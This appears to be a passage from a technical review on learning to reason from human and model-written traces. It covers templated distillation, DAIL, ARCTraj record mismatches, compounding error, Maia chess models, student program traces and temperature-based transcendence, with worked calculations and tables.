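If a model trained on sound reasoning in familiar wording still performs far worse than one that learned from QwQ, the habits of checking and starting again may explain the gap. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to supply those habits with a template. They analysed 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model using Newell and Simon's stages of human problem solving: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and drawing the results together. In nearly all the traces, phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" or "What if" marked the moves between stages.

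They then told GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, to work through the same stages and use the same kinds of phrases. They gave it up to five attempts at each question and kept only traces with correct answers. This produced 18,242 templated traces, which they compared with an equal number from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-32B, here in a version that could already follow instructions. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

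| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 76.8 | 49.0 |
| Questions and answers, no traces | 20.0 | 78.8 | 49.8 |
| Templated GPT-4o traces with wrong answers | 26.7 | 80.2 | 51.3 |
| Templated GPT-4o traces | 46.7 | 83.4 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 53.3 | 89.0 | 56.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the scores in that column correspond to 5, 6, 8, 14 and 16 correct answers. Even so, the gain from the templated traces is large. With the same template, GPT-4o solved only 5 problems, while the model trained on its traces solved 14, so that model can't simply have copied GPT-4o's skill. The fine-tuned models wrote much longer answers than before, which suggests that it probably learned to work for longer and check its results.

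The experiment does not isolate style from reasoning, because even the traces with wrong answers contained correct reasoning up to the end. Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves a model. The experiment also does not show whether the trained model's written checks reflect how it reaches its answers.

Their result seems to conflict with the Nvidia study, in which Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for very similar behaviour, suggested many of the same phrases and saw little benefit. But the Nvidia study's templated solutions covered only 50 problems and came from a different teacher, and its student was a base model. Any of these differences could matter. Since deleting the phrases from QwQ's traces had little effect, the useful part is probably the checking that follows a word like "wait", and a teacher can write text that looks like checking without checking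 anything.

Neither comparison used recordings of people thinking. But the template that worked came partly from a theory of how people solve problems, and it resembles a think-aloud report more than a finished solution. This makes it harder to attribute the poor results to human reasoning itself.

### DAIL: expanding expert solutions step by step

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, try to keep what experts know while changing how it is expressed. In their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), the student model rewrites each expert solution and then trains on the rewritten version.

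The rewriting addresses "didactic shortcuts", steps that an expert leaves out because a reader can supply them. In one example, an expert uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A phrase such as "solving the quadratic, we obtain" also hides a calculation. But a model that has already seen the solution can introduce "rationalization shortcuts", where it forces the algebra towards the next result without deriving it properly.

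DAIL deals with both problems in four steps.

1. A frozen copy of the student, called the teacher, receives the problem and the expert solution. The student receives only the problem.
2. The teacher writes a detailed solution in its own words. Its prompt tells it to derive every result and never to mention the reference solution.
3. Another frozen copy, the negative reference, receives the problem and a bare list of waypoints, which are the numbers and expressions that appear in the expert solution. For problems with a numerical answer, it also receives the answer. With the results but not the reasoning, it tends to jump from one result to the next.
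4. The student trains on the detailed solutions. At every token, the loss pulls its probabilities towards the teacher's and pushes them away from the negative reference's.

In step 2, reasoning models tend to mention the expert solution despite the instruction not to, and they check their work less because they already have the solution. For these models, Mendes and colleagues use mixed-policy rollouts, in which the two copies generate the text together. The student proposes each token, and the token stays if the teacher gives it a probability of at least τ = 0.8. Otherwise, the teacher samples a replacement from its own probabilities.

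This rule leaves the student less freedom than the name suggests. The teacher can give at most one token a probability of 0.8 or more, and when it gives none that much, the next token always comes from the teacher. If the teacher gives a token 0.85 and the student gives it 0.6, its final probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94. The student can therefore only make a token more likely if the teacher already gives it at least 0.8. The benefit probably comes from suppressing the teacher's less likely tokens, some of which would begin a reference to the expert solution.

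### The loss for one token

Write S for the student's probabilities, T for the teacher's and N for the negative reference's. The loss for one detailed solution is

L = Σₜ [ KL(S ‖ T) − γ KL(S ‖ N) ], with γ = 0.1

The sum runs over the tokens of the solution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v) ln( S(v) / T(v) )

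Here v runs over every token that could come next. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the solution has reached x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and only two tokens can follow. "Factor" begins a derivation, while "so" jumps to a root. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the negative reference 0.1 and 0.9, and the student 0.5 each. Then

KL(S ‖ T) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

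KL(S ‖ N) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511

and the loss is 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.172. The table shows how it changes as the student comes to prefer "factor".

| Student's probability of "factor" | KL(S ‖ T) | KL(S ‖ N) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.172 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.363 | −0.136 |
| 0.86 | 0.012 | 1.590 | −0.147 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 1.994 | −0.105 |

The negative reference moves the lowest loss from the teacher's own 0.80 to about 0.86, so the student ends up slightly less likely than the teacher to skip the derivation. By 0.95 the loss has risen again because the student is too far from the teacher.

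The behaviour-cloning loss depends only on the recorded token. If the teacher happened to write "so" here, that loss would reward the jump, whereas DAIL compares all possible tokens and would still favour "factor".

### Results on 417 competition problems

Mendes and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. The solutions came from a community website, and the detailed versions were about four times as long. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, and with NuRL, which adds hints when the model's attempts fail. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@128.

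| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO, the 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| GRPO and NuRL, the 417 problems | 8.0 / 30.8 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 11.0 / 46.7 |
| GRPO, over 40,000 other problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| DAIL, the 417 problems | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

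DAIL has the highest pass@128 on all three tests, but its pass@1 is below the untrained model's on two of them. It helped the model solve more problems within 128 attempts, but did not consistently make each attempt more likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning had few correct solutions to learn from, because the model so rarely solved these problems, and Mendes and colleagues think the model overfitted to a few lucky successes.

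DAIL's headline gain of "up to 31%" in pass@128 could be in percentage points or relative to the original score. The largest gain in the table is from 51.7% to 63.3%, which is 11.6 points, or 22% of the original score. The 31% presumably comes from the later experiments with Qwen3, whose mathematics scores appear mainly in charts. It is probably a relative gain, because on those tests DAIL needed half as many tokens to roughly match the untrained model, and in one printed set of scores, doubling the token limit added only 5 to 15 points.

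Fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions made the model worse. So did training on solutions that the model wrote after seeing only the final answer, an adaptation of STaR's hints. Training helped when the solutions combined the expert's steps with the model's own form. On BeyondAIME, matching the teacher alone raised pass@128 from 41.0% to 44.0%, and adding the negative reference raised it to 46.0%. Since that test has 100 problems, the negative reference accounts for about two of them, and most of the gain came from the expanded solutions.

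This supports the view that form is the main obstacle, but expansion adds missing steps as well as changing the wording. A skipped calculation is only a matter of style if the reader can supply it, so a model that can't is missing part of the content.

### Results on 669 olympiad proofs

Because DAIL needs no checkable answer, it can also train on proofs. Mendes and colleagues used 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, to train two Qwen3 reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer can't use such problems, so this experiment has no GRPO rows like those above.

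The trained models did better than the originals when limited to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens, so these limits are tight. The experiment therefore shows that the trained models found promising approaches sooner, but not that they could solve more problems without a limit. The researchers also cut off each training trace after 256 tokens, so the models mainly learned how an expert's approach begins, not how to complete a long proof.

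DAIL requires a model that is already fairly capable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, did not improve after training on the 417 AIME problems. Its pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24.0% and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Expert steps apparently help only if the model can fill in the steps between them.

### When the model can repair its own failures

Better ways to search through a model's own attempts could reduce the need for expert solutions. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, start from a trace that ended in a wrong answer and find early steps where the model was uncertain. They show the model the correct final answer and have it propose a different step, then have it continue from there without seeing the answer. If it reaches the correct answer, the new trace becomes training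 data.

With about eight traces per problem, the method solved 48% of 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 35% for independent attempts. Fine-tuning on the method's traces gave the highest score in five of six evaluations, although each method produced a different amount of training data.

The study includes no human-written solutions, so it can't show whether their content or their form makes them teach poorly. It does show that a known answer can sometimes replace a full solution. An adaptation of STaR also improved the model here but did harm in the DAIL experiments, perhaps because Mendes and colleagues had selected harder problems for their model. After eight traces, Aichberger and colleagues still had no correct trace for 52% of their problems, and expert steps can add the most on problems like these.

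### An experiment that could decide between content and form

A more decisive experiment would record competitors as they think aloud, before they know the answer, and have a reasoning model solve the same problems. The two sets should contain the same number of traces, matched in length, and every trace should end in a correct answer. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each set. The student models should come from several developers, so that one model family's tendencies don't favour the model-written traces.

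Recording spoken reasoning at this scale is manageable. At around 150 words a minute, a transcript as long as QwQ's average trace would take about 17 minutes of continuous speech, and the Nvidia study used only 50 problems. Matching that length would still require care, because people stop talking when the work is hardest.

The researchers could then paraphrase the human transcripts without adding steps and, in a separate condition, have a model fill in the missing steps, as DAIL does. They could also rewrite the model's traces as polished textbook solutions. If the student learned as little from these as from the volunteers' solutions, the cause would be the writing up, regardless of whether a human or a model did the reasoning.

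If live transcripts worked about as well as model traces, the Nvidia result would reflect the choice to use written explanations. If the transcripts worked only after paraphrasing, the problem would be their wording. If they also needed extra steps, the gaps in their reasoning would be part of the problem. If they still fell short after both changes, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the content of human reasoning is the problem.

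## Mistakes and detours in the human records

Written solutions tend to leave steps out, whereas a click log contains every action, including slips, workarounds and abandoned ideas. Before training on such logs, researchers need to know how much of the recorded activity belongs to a plan that works.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, examined this in ARCTraj, the collection of human solutions from the O2ARC website. They looked for record mismatches, which are gaps between what a person meant to do and what the recorded actions show. (Their own term is "misalignment".)

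### Three kinds of record mismatch

In ARC task 23b5c85d, the input grid contains several coloured rectangles, and the output is the smallest one, cropped out of the grid. For the test input, the answer is a 3-by-3 magenta square. Kim, Lee and Kim use attempts at this task to illustrate three categories of mismatch from Activity Theory, a psychological framework that describes what people do in terms of a person, a task and the available tools.

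- Missing tool: O2ARC has no crop operation, so a person who wants to crop the square has to copy it, paste it and resize the grid.
- Unfamiliar tool: a person who doesn't know about copy and paste moves the square across the grid step by step. This takes 16 actions, where two would have been enough.
- Wrong idea of the task: a person misunderstands the rule and finishes with the wrong grid. Kim, Lee and Kim call this "cognitive dissonance".

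A wrong idea of the task doesn't always fit the definition of a mismatch. If someone thinks the answer is the largest rectangle and extracts it, the recorded actions match their intention. Someone else may know the right rule but make a slip. Kim, Lee and Kim acknowledge that researchers can't identify such a slip from a log, because logs don't record intentions. They define the category by the wrong idea alone, but they detect it by checking whether the final grid is correct, which also picks up slips.

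All three mismatches also appear in task 53b68214, where the solver has to enlarge the grid to ten rows and continue a zigzag pattern. Many people expected resizing to keep the grid's contents, but O2ARC clears the grid, so they had to rebuild the pattern. Some painted cells one at a time, although the website lets them paint several at once. Others never resized the grid correctly.

For this task, Kim, Lee and Kim also count cycles as signs of a wrong idea, for example when someone pastes a shape and then undoes it. But a person who undoes a step may have noticed an error, and a solver might benefit from learning to correct errors in the same way.

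### Popular states and ideal actions

Since the logs don't record intentions, Kim, Lee and Kim infer them from the grids that different trajectories have in common. They call a grid a popular state if enough trajectories visit it. For a task with n trajectories, a grid s is popular if

N(s) ≥ √n

where N(s) is the number of trajectories that visit s. With 25 trajectories, which is about the average in ARCTraj, a grid needs at least 5 visits.

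An intention is a stretch of actions that leads from one popular state to the next. An ideal action is a single action, possibly hypothetical, that would make the same change. The detection algorithm uses these definitions in three steps.

1. It counts the visits to each grid and marks the popular states.
2. It splits each trajectory at its popular states. A stretch counts as aligned if one action leads directly to the next popular state. If the person took several actions, the algorithm checks whether a single O2ARC operation could have done the same. If so, it reports an unfamiliar tool, and if not, a missing tool.
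3. It compares the final grid with the correct answer and reports a wrong idea of the task if they differ.

(The printed pseudocode compares the result of each action with the next grid in the log. These always match, so the check makes sense only if "next" means the next popular state.)

The small puzzle from the first section, in which a coloured cell extends to the bottom of its column, shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose 25 people solve it in these ways:

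| Route | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Select both empty cells and paint them together | 15 | aligned |
| Paint the middle cell, then the bottom cell | 7 | aligned |
| Paint the bottom cell, then the middle cell | 3 | unfamiliar tool |

The people in the last two rows all used two actions where one would have been enough. Seven trajectories visit the grid with only the middle cell painted, which makes it a popular state, while only three visit the grid with only the bottom cell painted. The algorithm therefore flags those three trajectories as faulty but not the other seven.

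Kim, Lee and Kim describe a similar dependence in the cropping task. If only the starting grid and the answer are popular, the copy-and-paste route and the 16 moves both count as signs of a missing tool. If the grids along the copy-and-paste route are popular too, that route counts as aligned and the 16 moves count as a sign of an unfamiliar tool. The classification of one person's actions can therefore depend on what other people did.

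The choice of threshold also affects the number of popular states. Kim, Lee and Kim tried log n, √n and 0.2n, which gave 11.4, 6.5 and 7.1, and took the results as evidence that the method is robust. But √n and 0.2n both equal 5 when n is 25, so they were bound to give similar results on a typical task. The log n threshold gave 75% more popular states than √n.

The algorithm also counts trajectories rather than people, so three people who each tried a task twice could make a grid popular by themselves. ARCTraj has nearly twice as many trajectories as people per task.

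### How much of the record is mismatched

The table shows how the intentions in ARCTraj, and the actions within them, divide among the categories.

| Category | Share of intentions | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 4.15% | 27.54% |
| Unfamiliar tool | 2.31% | 11.30% |
| Wrong idea of the task | 2.43% | 11.59% |
| All mismatches | 8.89% | 50.43% |
| Aligned | 91.11% | 49.57% |

Mismatched intentions are fairly rare, but they contain half of all the actions. This is partly because an aligned intention is defined as a single action, so any longer stretch between popular states counts as a mismatch. The shares imply that a mismatched intention contains about ten actions on average. The imbalance would still matter for training, because the behaviour-cloning loss has one term per action, and about half of those terms would come from mismatched stretches.

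More than half of the mismatched actions come from missing tools. These may be the least worrying, since the person can have a sound plan that the website doesn't let them carry out directly. Adding a crop operation would shorten many of these records, but Kim, Lee and Kim warn that a very specialised tool, such as a resize operation that continues the existing pattern, might help with only a few tasks.

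Only 35.24% of whole trajectories are ideal, meaning that they contain no mismatches. Keeping only these would leave about 3,600 of ARCTraj's 10,193 valid trajectories, or nine per task on average. Because ideal trajectories are more common on simple tasks, the filter would remove the most data from the harder puzzles, where examples are probably most useful.

Missing tools explain only some of the differences between people's routes. Kim, Lee and Kim list the ten tasks on which trajectories had the fewest grids in common, and suggest that O2ARC lacked suitable operations for them. But two of the ten can be solved with a single action, so a suitable operation existed for those two, and many people did not use it.

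### Adding intention labels to a Decision Transformer

Kim, Lee and Kim also use popular states to label the training data. Their second algorithm gives every action between two popular states the same intention label, which identifies those two states. In the small puzzle, the three people who painted the bottom cell first would have the label "from the test input to the finished grid" on both of their actions, and the 15 people who painted both cells together would have it on their single action. The labels can therefore show that different actions had the same result.

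In the later ARCTraj paper, Kim, Choi and colleagues count "shared intentions", each of which is a pair of a region and an operation. By that definition, painting two cells together shares no intention with painting them one at a time, even though the finished grids are identical.

Kim, Lee and Kim tested the labels by adding them to the Decision Transformer that Park and colleagues had trained on human solutions. The extended model predicts the intention label g as well as the next grid, action and return-to-go, so its loss gains a fourth term, the cross-entropy Σᵢ CE(gᵢ, ĝᵢ). The labels are available only during training, so the model must infer the intention when it solves a test example.

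The researchers compared several kinds of label. Every model in the table also received a map of the objects in the grid.

| Intention label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.59% |
| The same constant for every action | 84.12% |
| Inferred from popular states | 89.44% |
| Drawn at random from unrelated tasks | 1.10% |

The tests were four sets of 2,000 augmented versions of ARC tasks. As in the experiment by Park and colleagues, the scores measure how well a model applies familiar rules to new grids, not whether it can discover an unfamiliar rule.

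The 5.85-point gain from inferred labels is probably not due to chance. The ablation gives no margins of error, but those in the earlier Decision Transformer experiment were only about half a point to one point. The half-point gain from the constant could easily be noise.

The collapse with random labels is harder to explain. Kim, Lee and Kim conclude that misleading labels confuse the model, but a model can often learn to ignore an irrelevant signal, as this one apparently did with the constant. A drop to 1.10% suggests that the model relied heavily on the labels or that training failed. Neither would show that the correct labels have to come from human behaviour. The exact grids that people visited would rarely recur among randomly generated ones, so a label presumably identifies a stage in the procedure. A script could supply stage numbers without human data, and comparing the correct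 labels with those would be more informative than comparing them with random labels.

Without the object map, adding intention labels made the Decision Transformer less accurate. Kim, Lee and Kim think the model needs information about objects before it can use intentions. The drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the later claim by Kim, Choi and colleagues that intention cues add 6 to 8 points "over demonstration-only baselines". The 5.85-point gain from intention labels came from a model that already had the object map.

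The experiment also may not show that labels can make up for faulty records. Park and colleagues had already rejected long or circular solutions and added a page to O2ARC where people could grade one another's solutions as good or bad. If Kim, Lee and Kim used the same selected solutions, most of the detours were gone before they added any labels.

### When popular routes are wrong

Both algorithms assume that most people follow similar and correct routes. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, provide evidence on when this assumption fails. They gave 75 ARC puzzles to 40 people in one experiment and 220 in another, and recorded every edit. They called a wrong answer a common error if at least five people submitted the same grid on their first attempt.

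In one puzzle, which involved completing a rotational pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer first time and 71 gave one of three common wrong answers, so at least 24 must have given the most common wrong answer. Even if all 220 people had attempted the puzzle, a state would have needed only 15 visits to count as popular under the square-root rule, so at least one wrong answer would have qualified.

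The detection algorithm would still flag trajectories that ended on that grid, because it checks the final answer. The labelling algorithm has no such check, so it would treat the move towards the wrong grid as a meaningful step. If someone reached that grid and then corrected the error, the algorithm would label the error as a step towards the right answer.

People can also reach wrong answers efficiently. Ahn and colleagues divided the number of edits each person made by the minimum needed to reach the answer that person submitted. In the two puzzles they examined closely, many people who made common errors used close to the minimum number of edits, as did many who answered correctly. Across all the puzzles, this ratio was uncorrelated with difficulty (r = −0.01). Removing long or roundabout trajectories would therefore leave many confident mistakes in the data.

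Good but unusual routes have the opposite problem. In the larger experiment, people's edits were much less alike on difficult puzzles than on easy ones (r = −0.83 between difficulty and similarity). This leaves fewer popular states on the puzzles where a solver most needs guidance. On the hardest puzzle, 12.3% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, 25 trajectories would include about three correct answers, too few to make even the correct grid a popular state. A sound multi-step solution would then pass through no popular states. Kim, Lee and Kim acknowledge that some of the stretches they flag may be creative or efficient alternatives, and leave these for future work.

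A wrong final grid can follow from mostly sound reasoning. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which groups ARC-style puzzles by concept, describes a person who correctly copied an object into a rectangle but wrongly deleted the original. It also reports a few puzzles with more than one reasonable answer. Keeping only the traces that end in the expected answer would therefore discard some defensible interpretations as well as mistakes.

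ARCTraj records whether each trajectory succeeded, so researchers could count visits only from successful attempts and count each person once. A common wrong answer would then get a low count unless people often corrected it later, but good routes that few people took would still get low counts too. Researchers could also calculate the fewest operations needed to reach the correct answer from each grid. A step makes progress if it reduces that number, regardless of how many people took it. In the small puzzle, one operation is enough at the start, and one is still needed after someone paints either cell alone. By this measure, the seven people who painted the middle cell first and the three who painted the bottom cell first each took one unnecessary action.

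## Whether learners copy human mistakes and shortcuts

A model trained on recordings like ARCTraj may repeat the mistakes people made. It may also make mistakes that none of them made, because its actions lead it into situations they never faced. But if people err in different places, a model that learns from all of them can make fewer mistakes than any one of them. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because websites record millions of games between players with known ratings, and an engine can judge every move.

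### How one slip leads to more

Suppose a model trained to copy people's actions on the O2ARC website makes a wrong move only 1% of the time. If a solution takes 20 steps and errors are independent, the model completes about 82% of its runs (0.99²⁰) without an error. The other 18% can go badly wrong because of what researchers call compounding error. In the small puzzle from the first section, for example, the model might paint the cell beside the 4 instead of the cell below it. If no person ever did that, the training data contain no example of what to do next, and the 1% error rate no longer applies.

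Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If the learner errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and a mistake costs at most 1 per step, then the total cost J over T steps satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

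For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, this allows up to 4 extra mistakes, whereas independent slips would add only 0.2 on average. A learner that never recovers from its first slip comes within about a factor of two of the limit in this example. It is wrong at step t if it has slipped at any step so far, so its expected number of mistakes is

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], with t running from 1 to T

The table applies this to three solution lengths, all with a 1% error rate. The shortest is the average solution length in ARCTraj, and the longest is the average in H-ARC.

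| Steps | Runs without a slip | Mistakes if the learner recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.97 | 4.00 |
| 31 | 73% | 0.31 | 4.50 | 9.61 |

The H-ARC solution is about four times as long, but a learner that never recovers makes about 13 times as many mistakes on it.

Written solutions have far more steps than click logs. If a model wrote one harmful token in every thousand, only 5% of its 3,000-token solutions would be free of them. Most unusual tokens do no harm, and a model can find and correct an error if it has learned how. This may be partly why Qwen2.5-32B learned more from the reasoning model QwQ's traces, which contain many checks and fresh starts, than from the volunteers' solutions.

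Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner attempts the task, the demonstrator indicates the right action in every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. On O2ARC, u should be small, since a person can reverse most slips with one undo. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the demonstrator gives no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case. However, the proof uses specially constructed tasks, and mistakes are probably easier to correct on a website with an undo button.

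To use DAgger on ARC, people would have to correct the model's half-finished grids, and no existing recordings include such corrections. For puzzles with known answers, a script could do this instead by finding the shortest sequence of operations from any grid to the correct one.

Cleaning the recordings can make compounding error worse. When Park and colleagues rejected solutions that returned to an earlier grid, they also lost any examples of people noticing a mistake and undoing it.

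Learners also find their own shortcuts. Some of SOAR's programs returned stored grids, and DAIL penalises leaps that its own model tends to make when it already knows the results. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that language models given programming-contest problems often recall a memorised code template instead of working through the logic. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on problems from the contest site Codeforces, its score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell from 76.0% to 43.9%. After training on contest problems rewritten as everyday stories, with steps taken from running a correct program, it scored 77.0%. Memorised templates might explain the fall, but so might training on one narrow format.

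### Chess models that copy blunders

Maia is a family of chess models that predict the move a person would play, which is often not the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes the first version. It has nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million online games between players in its band. The average rating on the site was 1525. Leela, an engine with a similar design, becomes superhuman after training on the same number of games against itself. The two differ because Maia learns to predict human players' moves rather than its own.

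Maia matched between 46% and 53% of people's moves, while Leela matched at most 46% and the engine Stockfish at most 41%. Each Maia network was most accurate on players near its own rating band, usually one band higher. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it weaker, but even the shallowest versions matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'. This suggests that Maia makes human mistakes because it learned from human games, since a weak solver doesn't automatically make them.

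McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, though every model predicted them less accurately than good moves. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. It attributes the difficulty of predicting bad moves to their being more random. But Maia-2 improved on Maia more for blunders and errors than for the best moves, so at least some human mistakes are regular enough to learn.

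The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original on the same test. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found that Maia-3 matched human moves substantially better when it also received the seven previous positions. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) adds the players' clocks, and its model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was almost out of time. Maia-3 had not trained on such positions, which partly explains the gap, but shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. Some mistakes that look random can therefore be predicted from information that a record of moves omits, such as the time a player has left.

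### What a model knows when it blunders

A model that copies a beginner's mistake may still contain the knowledge needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than a million positions where the chess model Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and plays the best move at a high one. They first used simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting.

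They then tried to recover the better moves, either by amplifying internal features associated with a concept or by retraining only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a move. The table gives the percentage of positions where the model chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original model | Concept features amplified | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
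| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest score only to 16.3%. A new output layer trained only on the model's states at the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest setting, so the low-rating states must contain most of the information needed to choose well.

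The 82.8% probably overstates how easily someone could correct the model in practice. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts and tested it on positions where that concept mattered. On positions that involved other concepts, the new layers generally did worse than the original, so someone would have to know which concept the model was neglecting before choosing a layer. The concepts also describe only the current board, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can still plan several moves ahead. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

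A model trained on both good and bad human traces can keep the two apart if the traces are labelled. Maia-2 learned from chess players of all levels, but users can choose which level it imitates by setting a rating. ARCTraj records whether each attempt succeeded, so a solver could be trained with that label as an input and then always run with it set to success. This would help only if the label separated sound reasoning from lucky guesses, and a lucky guess can also produce a correct final grid.

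### Learning from students' failed programs

Mistakes can be useful in training data when the record also shows how someone corrected them. Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, using data from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program by drawing pictures, composing music and building games. (This is Alexis Ross, not the Stéphane Ross who worked on DAgger.) Each trace contains every version of a program that a student ran, in order. The traces cover nine years and more than a million users.

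The researchers trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on three kinds of data:

- the students' real traces
- the final programs alone
- synthetic traces that build up each final program by adding lines

The model trained on real traces reproduced some of the students' detours. One measure of these was goal backtracking, the share of a student's edits that moved the program further from its final version. Backtracking in the model's traces correlated with backtracking in the real ones, especially for assignments common in the training data. The correlation was slightly weaker for students whose work the model had not trained on. The synthetic traces contain no such backtracking, because every step adds a line that belongs in the final program.

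Copying detours did not make the final programs worse. The model trained on traces wrote final programs about as similar to the students' own as the model trained on final programs alone, and its programs were more varied. In a test with OLMo-2, a larger, billion-parameter model, training on traces produced final programs closer to the students' own than training on final programs did, even though the researchers had cut the trace data to the same amount of text.

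Ross and colleagues also gave the models programs that had failed to run and had them continue the trace. The model trained on real traces ended with a working program 60–64% of the time, compared with 39–45% for the model trained on synthetic traces. However, the synthetic-trace model had learned only to add lines, which often can't repair a faulty one. A fairer comparison used synthetic traces with both additions and deletions anywhere in the program, and the model trained on those still succeeded only 40–41% of the time. The researchers suggest that students' edits show which parts of a program tend to go wrong, whereas random edits don't distinguish between lines.

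Success here means only that the program ran without an error, which could be achieved by deleting the faulty line without completing the assignment. None of the synthetic traces imitated realistic mistakes followed by their corrections, so the experiment shows that students' edits are better than arbitrary ones, but not that useful edits have to come from people.

The model also received a code for each student, learned from that student's traces. Replacing a student's code with that of a strong student, one with many traces and little backtracking, made the model more likely to reach a working program, but its output was less like what the original student went on to write. As with Maia-2's ratings, information about who produced a trace lets a model learn from weaker work without having to imitate it later.

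### When different mistakes cancel out

A model can also outperform its demonstrators without any information about their skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, using only the moves and the result of each game. The 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the 1500 model did not surpass its players.

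The explanation depends on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable action. If the model gives action *a* the probability p(a), then sampling at temperature τ changes this to

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible actions. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches 0, the model almost always chooses the most probable action, which works like a vote among the demonstrators.

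If three solvers each get a different third of the problems wrong, two of the three answer each problem correctly. A model that has learned their answers perfectly gives each answer a probability equal to the share of solvers who chose it, so the correct answer has a probability of 2/3. Sampling at temperature τ = 0.5 raises this to (2/3)² / [(2/3)² + (1/3)²] = 80%. If all three solvers instead give the same wrong answers to the same third of the problems, the model gives those answers a probability of 1, and changing the temperature makes no difference.

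| Three solvers | Best solver | Model at τ = 1 | Model at τ = 0.5 | Model at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong on a different third | 67% | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |
| All wrong on the same third, in the same way | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Two wrong on the same third, in the same way; one always right | 100% | 78% | 73% | 67% |

In the bottom row, the third solver is always right but the other two outvote it, so a lower temperature makes the model worse.

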